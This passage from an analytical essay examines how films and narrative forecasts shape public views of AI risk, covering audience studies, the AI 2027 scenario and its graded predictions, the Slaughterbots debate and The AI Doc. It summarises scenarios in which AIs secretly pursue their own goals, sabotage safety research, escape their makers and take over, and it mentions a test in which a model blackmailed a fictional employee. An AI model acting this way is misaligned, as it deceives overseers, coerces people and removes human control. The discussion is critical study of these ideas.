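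Carpenter and Kevin Young also studied films directly, in research they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. Being reminded of the films had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first.

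Young and Carpenter controlled when people thought about the films but not who had spent years watching science fiction, so only the first part is an experiment. People who already distrust machines may simply enjoy films about machines going wrong. The stronger reaction among fans who had just been reminded of the films is more suggestive, since the reminder probably wouldn't matter if the films meant nothing to them. Still, this reaction appeared only among the keenest viewers, and reading a list of titles is a weak substitute for watching a film.

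Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch a full film, either *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with dementia befriends the robot that looks after him, or a science-fiction comedy with no robots. Those who saw *Robot and Frank* reported a clearer idea of what a care robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale. When the students answered again about two weeks later, the difference was still 0.97 points.

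The students who had seen the robot were not statistically significantly more willing to use one, either straight after the film (a difference of 0.16 points) or later (0.12 points). With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better may also put some people off it. The students rated how clear their ideas were, but nobody checked whether the ideas were correct. As the trial with Tolkien's characters showed, people can feel that a story has taught them more than it has.

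This evidence is encouraging but incomplete for a film about misalignment. It suggests that one viewing can give people a lasting picture of a machine they have never encountered. A picture of a gentle robot helping an old man may do little harm, but people may find a picture of Skynet just as clear and hard to forget.

A far-fetched setting may partly protect audiences from a story's errors. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by Rapp's team in which readers used information from a fantasy story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from a story set in ordinary surroundings. Errors in a realistic drama are therefore probably riskier, but audiences might also absorb correct ideas better from one.

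### What surveys add

The evidence from surveys of larger groups is less clear. Nader and colleagues compared people who thought that entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who thought it doesn't. Among those who took a definite view on relationships, 42% of the first group said they could feel affection for an AI, compared with 15% of the second. The first group was also more optimistic about AI's future and less likely to say that AI could replace human jobs (54% compared with 69%).

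The difference was much smaller on the subject closest to *The Terminator*. About 24% of those who found entertainment realistic said AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who didn't. Nader and colleagues report this gap as statistically significant, but with groups of 455 and 175 people, it could easily be due to chance. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to expect a takeover.

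Even the large differences don't show that films changed anyone's mind. Someone who already likes the idea of an AI companion may find *Her* more realistic for that reason. The survey also took place in 2020, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. People who can try the technology themselves may rely less on films for their idea of it.

In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, Riek, Adams and Robinson asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more of them had more positive attitudes to robots. This seems to conflict with Young and Carpenter's finding about science-fiction fans, but both could be true. A fan might want a robot like Wall-E at home and still oppose robots that choose whom to shoot. People who already like robots are also more likely to watch films about them, so the films may not have caused the positive attitudes.

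*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects on non-specialists are complex and depend heavily on context. These studies fit that conclusion. They don't support the idea that frightening films simply frighten the public, but they are also too few and too small to show that a particular film has no effect.

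More recent experiments try to separate features that films usually combine. In one experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), some participants read that an AI called Corion could act independently. In another, people read that it had feelings and moods. Everyone then read the same description of Corion's working day and answered questions about harm, caution and how people should treat AIs. A producer could borrow this method by showing preview audiences two versions of a scene, one in which the machine becomes conscious and one in which it doesn't. If viewers find both equally tense, the writer can leave the awakening out. A third version that is almost certain to frighten people could show whether the questions can detect a change in their views. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* included a similar check, in which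 one group read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI.

### Questions for checking a script

A writer and an adviser could go through these questions before filming, when the script is still easy to change. The script doesn't need a perfect answer to every question, and a film with a robot in it can still teach people about misalignment.

- Can someone describe the machine's goal in one sentence without mentioning hatred, revenge or freedom? If not, the audience probably can't either.
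- Do viewers see where the goal came from, such as a careless instruction or a badly chosen reward?
- If the machine never became conscious, would it still do the same harm? If it would, the script may not need the awakening.
- Does the machine's body do anything that software couldn't? If the body is only there to give the camera something to film, could the camera film the results of the machine's decisions?
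- Who besides the inventor could have prevented the disaster, and does the audience meet any of them?
- Would the heroes' way of stopping the machine work if there were copies of it somewhere else?
- When people who have read the script once explain why the machine became dangerous, do they give the reason the writer intended?

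## Forecasts written as stories: AI 2027 and its successors

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April as their best guess about how superhuman AI would arrive. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, whereas screenwriters usually choose a future because it would make a good film. The story has spies, a whistleblower and the end of the world, but it also has dates and numbers that people can compare with what has happened since.

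### The plot and how the authors wrote it

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that become good at coding and then at AI research. By early 2027 they have nearly automated coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. The AIs then speed up the research that improves them, and by the end of the year they far surpass the best humans at every intellectual task. They have also developed their own goals, and staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research. After an employee leaks the warnings to *The New York Times*, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. If the committee votes to race on, the AIs take over and kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

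Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and published another year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date on the 2021 scenario could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed.

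Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who ranks first in the all-time standings of a RAND forecasting programme, began the new project in early 2024. They and their colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 war games and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts.

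The website also has research supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after AI automates coding, the goals AIs might have, and security. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team had done only some of this research when it began the story. The team did much of the work on computing power early and copied the numbers into the scenario. It also listed several hypotheses about AIs' goals and used the one it thought most likely. The timelines and speed supplements came later. They had some influence on the spacing of events, but the team mostly used them to explain what it already thought, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

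The date in the title started as Kokotajlo's judgement, and the published model came afterwards. The date could still be right, but readers who assume the model produced it will think it is better supported than it is.

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Lifland says they also worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

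AI 2027 received much more attention than Lifland had expected, and he puts the response at about the 90th percentile of what he thought possible. The US vice-president read it. Many other people know the story only from adaptations, such as the 80,000 Hours video, which has millions of views, so they got the plot without the supplements.

### How a scenario forecast differs from fiction

Kokotajlo explained the difference between forecasting and fiction to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He said that most fiction is written to entertain or prove a point, and that it is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly, whereas he and his colleagues were trying to guess what would happen. He had noticed the contrast some years earlier at a scenario-writing workshop, where some people wrote timelines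 that began in the present and attached dates to events, while others invented a character and described a day in that person's life.

This is a difference in the writer's intent, which readers can't see on the page, since a novelist could make up dates too. Readers can check whether the claims are specific enough to turn out wrong, and whether the author goes back to them afterwards.

Kokotajlo also thinks that writing down concrete steps shows people what they have overlooked. During one war game, someone suggested asking a very capable AI to build a reliable lie detector for humans. The players realised that two rival governments could use it to question each other's leaders every day and check that they were keeping a treaty. But a president could also use it to test officials' loyalty, and in the game this led to a coup and a countercoup. While writing an earlier scenario, which he never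 published, Kokotajlo realised that AI companies that had fallen behind might start calling for regulation to slow the leader down.

Lifland says the AI 2027 team spent some time on a slowdown ending in which solving misalignment takes longer than two or three months, but could not find a realistic way for governments to allow that much time. The slowdown ending they published therefore depends on luck, because its characters never have time to be confident that their AI is safe. The team's failure is a reason to look harder at how countries might agree to a long pause. It is weaker evidence that countries couldn't agree to one, since a few writers may have failed to think of a way.

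The other argument for writing forecasts as stories is that people can check them. Kokotajlo complains that experts who never write down their expectations can't be held to them. He also recommends scenario writing to amateurs, who can write a scenario in three hours and then compare it with someone else's. If two people's scenarios agree until 2028 and then diverge, the writers know what they disagree about and roughly when they will find out who was right.

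### How the dated predictions have done

The nonprofit behind the forecast has graded it several times by comparing the pace of real events with the story's. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they are taking twice as long.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. At that speed, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months, so the most dramatic year of the story would begin at about the end of 2027 and last until the middle of 2029. The 65% figure is an average over categories such as revenue and benchmark scores. Averaging over the 15 separate predictions gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%, but the graders trusted those two figures less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing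 power.

An article on Second Thoughts, a website about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction. The whole plot depends on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of improving AI software, and this had reached only 17% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the forecast.

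By August, AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the story. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, which was less than three months old, such a large speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance.

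| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months ahead |
| Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones | About seven months behind |
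| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| A protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington | No such protest |
| The stock market up 30% | It was not |

The last two rows come from a check by *MIT Technology Review* in December 2026, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. The magazine found the forecast largely right about AI companies' revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, and skill at hacking and coding, but much less accurate about how society would respond. Until a few weeks earlier, Johannes Haus, a consultant who had independently broken the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses, had put progress at about 70% of the projected pace.

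Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario shows the same pattern. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked its claims and found that the technical ones held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is a problem for stories meant as forecasts. Computing power can be forecast by extending a graph, but a plot also depends on harder predictions, such as what the president will do. The parts of *AI 2027* that make it read like a thriller are often those with the worst record.

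The November result is also less certain than "five months ahead" suggests. METR relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, some of it staff estimates. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Present systems are far more capable, so the trial is probably a poor guide to how useful they are, but it shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

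Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much less favourable verdict by looking at the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. *AI 2027* implies tasks more than 110 times as long as those AI manages in internal work at OpenAI and Google. The two findings can both be right, because an AI that fails at long, messy projects might still speed up research if it does thousands of short jobs well. But the disagreement shows that a dated forecast doesn't settle arguments unless people agree on what to measure.

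The graders' biggest forecasting error by August concerned public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but they felt that AI had become more prominent and wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. Another measure may have been better, but forecasters are tempted to blame a measure that contradicts their forecasts.

None of these grades tests the central warning, because the secretly hostile AIs, the vote and the takeover are all set in 2027 or later. High revenue in 2026 is good evidence for AI 2027's forecast of how quickly the industry would grow, but only weak evidence that AIs will try to kill people.

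### How the authors' own dates moved

While events were catching up with the story, its authors' forecasts for AGI (AI that can do essentially all intellectual work as well as people) were moving later. Kokotajlo's median date was about 2027 when the project began, 2028 at publication, and later about 2030. Lifland had longer timelines throughout, with a median of 2035 at one point.

The forecast dates then moved earlier. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

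Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But the story and the video stayed the same, so someone who watched the video in 2025 would not have known that the forecasters later thought 2027 was too early, or that they then changed their minds again.

### What readers took for the forecast

AI 2027's writers never expected the whole story to come true. Lifland says they tried to give their real opinion on the main points, such as the rough date, the misalignment and the government's involvement, but had to fill in details they thought unlikely. They thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would have the specific goals described in the story. J. D. Vance wins the 2028 election in the story, but Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that they were not at all confident he would even run.

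The most important example is the extinction scene, which is probably the one viewers remember best. When they wrote the story, many of Lifland's co-authors thought the chance that a misaligned AI in control of the world would kill everyone was close to 50%. Lifland now thinks it is less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of the AI's resources.

Nobody seems to have surveyed readers about which parts they took seriously, and the authors' impressions differ. Kokotajlo thought most people understood the story as one possibility among many. Lifland found that more people than expected fixated on 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. He blames the title, at least partly. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians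 were somewhat later.

The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) is easy to confuse with the median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 13% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. A story has to set the event in some year, and the mode is a sensible choice, but putting that year in the title emphasizes the least certain part of the forecast. The title is also most of what readers are likely to repeat.

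Lifland still thinks the effect was good overall. Many people concluded that powerful AI could arrive soon, which was roughly what the authors meant. He also suspects that people who entered AI safety because of the scenario understand the danger more clearly than those who came to it in other ways. A short survey could test this by asking readers which of the story's events its authors expected.

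### The critics and the replies

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction". Other critics were more worried that people would believe it. According to Sun, Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang think it uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable and hides how much people can still change the outcome. The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. The pseudonymous blogger titotal found errors in the timelines model and argued that the scenario created a dangerous illusion of certainty.

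Kokotajlo replied that AI 2027 presents its story as one of many possible futures, and that the chance of exactly this one is extremely small because every added claim lowers it. Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such exercises have little value. He argues that without precise claims, other people would have nothing definite to disagree with.

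The critics have the stronger case about the model. One of the published graphs contained an error. The length of coding tasks AI could do grew at only 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the model actually implied. Lifland didn't fully trust the model either. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own was 2030. But outsiders found the faults within a few months, and they could do so only because the reasoning had been published. They could not have found the same mistakes in a film-maker's unpublished reasoning.

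Another objection is that the story runs too smoothly, with AI improving on schedule and no unrelated war or financial crash interrupting it. Lifland largely concedes this. A very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will leave it out. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such surprises. They held back partly because any particular one would be very unlikely, and critics could mock them for choosing it.

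Some critics say *AI 2027* resembles a funding pitch. A company that wants billions of dollars would like investors to believe that AI will soon automate research, that the leader will have an enormous advantage and that China is close behind. Kokotajlo says this concern keeps him up at night a bit. He expects companies to quote the scenario when they raise money or cut corners on safety, but he argues that they would find another excuse without it, and that the public can't steer away from a danger nobody mentions. His first argument is plausible for companies that already had investors. It is harder to know whether the story persuades people who had not yet decided. Either way, the resemblance doesn't show that the scenario's claims are false.

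The last complaint comes from Alexander, one of the scenario's authors. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he writes that a lot of people seem to have missed the supplements, which he thinks turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a serious contribution to the debate. The website does show some forecasts in a panel beside the text that updates as readers scroll, but viewers of an adaptation don't see it. Readers could also easily miss that Alexander himself was sceptical of how fast robots transform the economy in the story.

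### Stories that followed

Kokotajlo hoped other people would write competing scenarios, and his team offered prizes for them. About 15 people entered, and he thought most of the entries were poor. In one, everything stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of a data centre. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global government. He particularly wanted optimists to write detailed accounts of how things would go well. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the benefits of powerful AI but has no dates, and Kokotajlo complains that it assumes someone has solved misalignment. He thinks his own team's slowdown ending is the most detailed positive vision available.

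His team then published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which grew out of a plan to add recommendations to *AI 2027* as extra branches. Unlike *AI 2027*, which described what the team expected to happen, it describes what the team thinks governments and companies should do, including making an international agreement to slow AI development. In the scenario, countries hold AI at about the level of top human experts for years.

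People can't grade a plan like this in the same way. If 2030 arrives without an agreement, that will show that nobody followed the plan, not that the plan was bad. Readers can still use its detail to judge whether each step would work if governments tried it. But because the two projects look alike and come from the same team, some readers may take the hopeful one for a prediction or suspect that the frightening one was a recommendation.

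Yudkowsky had warned against treating fiction as evidence, but he later used a story himself. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, includes a long story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it, gains influence over people and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that real events would not follow this course. They are confident of the ending but not of how it would come about, and they use the story to show at least one way it could happen.

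*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the AI company Mechanize, criticizes the book for relying on stories and analogies, and argues that its theory makes no distinctive predictions anyone could check before the disaster. Yudkowsky usually answers such objections by saying that a beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without predicting a single move. But we know this because champions have beaten beginners in countless games, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines. Sable is therefore a useful illustration of the argument but gives it little independent support.

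*AI 2027* avoids part of this criticism because anyone can check some of its predictions, such as a company's revenue. But the checkable predictions are mostly about how fast AI improves. Sceptics could reasonably say that its account of AIs turning on people is as hard to test beforehand as the story of Sable.

Sceptics of AI doom can write scenarios too. In titotal's *Slopworld 2035*, the trouble comes from mediocre AI that people trust with too much. It is as much an invented future as *AI 2027*, but reading the two together shows that vivid, plausible stories can lead to different conclusions.

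### Whether more endings help

The two endings of *AI 2027* correct the misunderstanding that people can't affect the outcome. They also draw attention to the decision to let AIs think in a form humans can't read. Alexander hopes researchers who are considering it will remember that this choice doomed humanity in the story.

The two endings of AI 2027 show little of the uncertainty about the date or the speed of progress, because they share everything that comes before the vote where they split. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Both endings fall within that 30%, and adding a third and a fourth after the same vote would still leave the other 70% undescribed.

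A set of separate scenarios can cover a wider range of futures. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published a set whose futures differ in how far AI advances and how countries respond, instead of dividing only at the end. Someone planning a policy can check whether it would work in all of them. A policy that helps only if AI takes off in 2027 is riskier than one that would also help if progress stalled.

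But when a set of scenarios comes without probabilities, readers may assume they are equally likely, as they may with a film's two endings, and forget that something else could happen. Considering more scenarios can also make people's estimates worse, as it did for Tetlock's experts. Giving a probability to each scenario, and to "none of these", could prevent some of these errors.

A set of scenarios is also harder to turn into a popular video. It has no single hero or ending, and people who retell it will probably keep the most exciting scenario and drop the rest. Writers who want a large audience may therefore do better to tell one story and state how likely it is. *AI 2027* already stops at the vote and asks readers to choose an ending. Its writers thought the race ending was more likely, and the two buttons would be a good place to show how much more likely.

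## Films made to carry a message about AI

*AI 2027* has its own website, so it could be updated with a note about the date seven months after publication. Film-makers can rarely change a film once it is in cinemas, and many other people can change it before then. A researcher's idea usually passes through a premise, a script, an adviser, some investors, an edit and an advertising campaign before it reaches an audience.

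### From a paper to a scene

In the summer of 2024, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI brought film-makers and AI researchers together for two days to write scenes. The institute's *Exploring the Ethics of AI through Narrative* (2025) is a conversation between two of them: Sophie Barthes, who directed *The Pod Generation*, a film about artificial wombs, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell. They started from a paper Thickstun had written on watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated text so that someone can later check whether a model wrote it. They first had to work out what might interest anyone about a watermark, and settled on a story about watermarking auditors.

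Thickstun wanted to stay faithful to the paper and found it hard. He came to sympathize with screenwriters who get technology wrong, because he saw how easily drama takes precedence over accuracy. Barthes worried about lecturing the audience. Both thought AI was especially difficult to film. Thickstun said that a story about computers in the 1950s could at least show the computer on screen, but that intelligence has no visible form.

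This was a short exercise (Barthes remembers having about ten minutes to write), and it didn't lead to a finished film. But the two of them had no investor to please, and the researcher was a co-writer. If accuracy was hard to keep even then, money isn't the only cause.

Later stages of production can make a film even less accurate. A watermark test gives a statistical answer, and heavy editing of the text can weaken the signal. Suppose a studio makes a thriller about the auditors who run these tests. It is hard to build a scene around a probability, so the writer gives them a scanner that flashes red when a machine wrote the text. An adviser objects, and the writer adds a line about false alarms. The investors want a star, so the team becomes one genius. A test audience gets restless during the line about false alarms, so the editor cuts it. The trailer, which many more people see than the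 film, shows the red light.

Everyone in this invented example acts reasonably, but only the writer speaks to the adviser. Advisers can usually object but can't veto anything, and their work may finish before the edit begins. The people who can stop a mistake are first the writer and director, then whoever has the right to approve the final cut, often the studio. The distributor generally controls the trailer. An adviser negotiating a contract should therefore ask to see a late cut and the trailer while they can still be changed.

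Making the qualification part of the premise is safer still. If the thriller is about a student whom the scanner wrongly accuses, the editor can't cut the false alarms, because the plot depends on them.

### *Slaughterbots*

*Slaughterbots* (2017) is unusual because an expert started the project. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted governments to ban weapons that find and attack targets without further human intervention. Russell (2022) describes giving dozens of presentations, leading a delegation to the White House and helping to launch an open letter that 4,667 AI researchers signed. Meanwhile, the media kept linking the subject to Terminators. Russell thought this made people dismiss the weapons as science fiction, or think the danger was a conscious machine that hated them.

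Russell made an eight-minute film to show people the danger of autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute paid for it, and he worked with writers and film-makers at Space Digital, an effects company. In one storyline, the head of an arms manufacturer demonstrates a tiny drone that can recognise a person and kill them with a small explosive charge. In the other, unknown attackers use these drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Russell appears at the end to ask for a ban on such weapons.

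The danger in the film comes from scale, not from machines that are conscious or hate people. Because nobody has to steer each drone, a few people could launch a million of them. The plot depends on this mechanism, so an editor could not have cut it.

The film premiered at a United Nations meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva and soon had millions of views online. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales presentation was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russia opposed a treaty, so the ambassador had a reason to say this whatever he thought of the film. Russell also noticed that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace Terminators in news stories about autonomous weapons. He gives no count, but if he is right, the film gave people who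 never watched it a more accurate picture of these weapons.

### The dispute over realism

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind its policy on autonomy in weapons, replied a month later. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film worked very well as propaganda and failed miserably as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology was feasible. His objection, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, was to four assumptions about what people would do with it:

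- Governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody would have an effective defence.
- Governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists could carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to fanciful. He wrote that the drones in the film "could be defeated by something as simple as chicken wire." The film shows larger drones blasting through walls to let the small ones in, and Scharre's answer to this was several layers of defence.

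The future shown in the film depends on all four assumptions being true. If each had a 50% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all four being true would be about 6%.

Russell replied in January 2018 with three co-authors, including Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who had co-founded the institute that paid for the film. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), reproduces much of their reply. They argued that weapons that need no individual supervision can, as a matter of logic, be weapons of mass destruction. They also gave evidence for the separate steps. Manufacturers were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small anti-personnel drone, although it still needed a radio link. The US Air Force had released 103 tiny drones from three fighter jets. British countermeasures in the Blitz were still at most 1.5% effective after nine months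 and 40,000 bomber sorties. The Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion would probably have bought millions of drones on the black market.

This evidence varies in strength. The Switchblade and the Air Force test make mass production look plausible. The Blitz shows that a country can badly need a defence and fail to develop one quickly, but stopping high-altitude bombers is a very different problem from stopping a drone that weighs less than a phone. The Islamic State calculation is based on the assumption that the drones would be for sale on the black market, a point Scharre disputed.

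In his final contribution, which IEEE Spectrum (2018) published in February, Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technologically feasible. Their main disagreement was about how governments and other institutions would respond, which is a question of politics as much as engineering. Thirteen homemade drones had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, expected larger and more autonomous attacks of this kind, but not on the scale of mass destruction.

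So far, events have been closer to Scharre's forecast than to the film. Choussat (2026) reports that people still pilot most small drones in war, with AI taking over only for the last part of an attack. One reason is that a drone on a battlefield has to tell enemies from friends and cope with camouflage and decoys. But battlefields are an imperfect test of the film's scenario, because attackers who want to kill everyone in a lecture hall don't have those problems. The Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years looks much too long. According to Russell, a UN report found that Turkish-made drones had autonomously hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The media scholar Jutta Weber complains that for years people presented autonomous weapons as a problem for the far future.

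*Slaughterbots* avoided the difficulties of the invented thriller because its expert and its funder wanted the same film. Their agreement kept the mechanism intact, but it also meant that nobody with power over the script had a reason to question the four assumptions. Russell's group could have asked a sceptic such as Scharre to read the script first. They might then have kept every scene but added a sentence to Russell's closing speech about what governments would have to get wrong for the film's events to happen.

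### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, came out in American cinemas in March 2026. Its great advantage is its access to the leaders of AI companies. Roher interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk agreed but never turned up. Such interviews are hard to get. The director of another documentary, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, couldn't get one with Altman and made a chatbot imitation of him instead.

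Famous interviewees did not bring a large cinema audience. The film made $1.3 million at the box office, according to early figures, which is about 110,000 tickets at $12 each. Even if everyone stayed for the full 104 minutes, the total is about 11 million viewer-minutes, roughly an eighth of the total for the 80,000 Hours video about *AI 2027*. Home viewing may have added many more. Unlike many of the video's viewers, cinema-goers saw the whole argument.

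The most detailed attack on the film is Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. False balance means treating two positions as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one. She thinks Roher does this by putting Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, alongside Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. She also objects that the most frightening predictions come first, and that viewers never hear the interviewees' more extreme proposals, such as Connor Leahy's call for a 20-year pause in AI development.

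The comparison between Li and Yudkowsky is unfair to the film. Its interviewees also include Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most eminent researchers, who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who think talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. Experts disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, and nobody has evidence that settles the question the way evidence has settled that smoking causes cancer. A documentary that gave equal time to people who deny the link between smoking and cancer would mislead viewers because that evidence exists.

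Weiss-Blatt is more convincing when she says the film doesn't challenge its speakers. Other reviewers she quotes called it toothless or said Roher treated his subjects too gently. One thought the first half resembled an overlong advertisement for AI, because the enthusiasts got as little pushback as the pessimists. This suggests that Roher accepts what each speaker tells him, which is a different fault from favouring one side. Even so, 86% of the 57 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive, and the site's summary calls the film balanced. But the critics did not check what viewers learned from it.

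She also disputes three specific claims.

| Claim in the film | Weiss-Blatt's objection | What can be said in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model learned on its own to blackmail a fictional employee | Researchers put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got this result | Nobody had to train it to blackmail people, but viewers need to know about the set-up to judge how likely this is elsewhere |
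| Selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI | Laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already apply to AI | Many of those laws concern how companies use or sell AI, so the slogan exaggerates a real gap in rules about building it |
| Data centres could leave people without drinking water | Data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, used 905 million gallons in a year, while its golf courses used 29 billion | A small share of a county's water could still matter in one town, but the film needed to name the town |

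All three claims have some basis, but in each case the speaker left out a qualification and the editors let the claim stand. The directors could have corrected each one with a caption lasting a few seconds, without repeating any interviews. The blackmail claim matters most because it is about how misalignment arises, and because Weiss-Blatt found that reviewers kept repeating it.

Part of Weiss-Blatt's case concerns the film's origins. The producers have said that Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, approached them to discuss AI, and that they chose the subject after watching his presentation *The AI Dilemma*. The film presents Harris as someone between the two camps, and it ends with his call to action and a scannable code for a website. His centre had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work on AI policy and messaging. The grant doesn't make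 Harris wrong, and Weiss-Blatt doesn't show that it paid for the film, but viewers would probably have liked to know that Harris had helped to start the project.

Another documentary, Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June 2026. Holt interviews scientists and entrepreneurs who have changed their minds about AI, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind it and now wants to warn people. This is a clever way to get a plot without inventing one, because a change of mind is a real event with reasons behind it. Weitzman (2026), reviewing the film for TheWrap, nevertheless thought its scariest lesson might be about the people who made AI rather than AI itself.

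### *Artificial*

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, a comedy drama written by Simon Rich, is entirely about those people. It covers the period around November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. Andrew Garfield plays Altman, and Yura Borisov plays Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who helped remove him.

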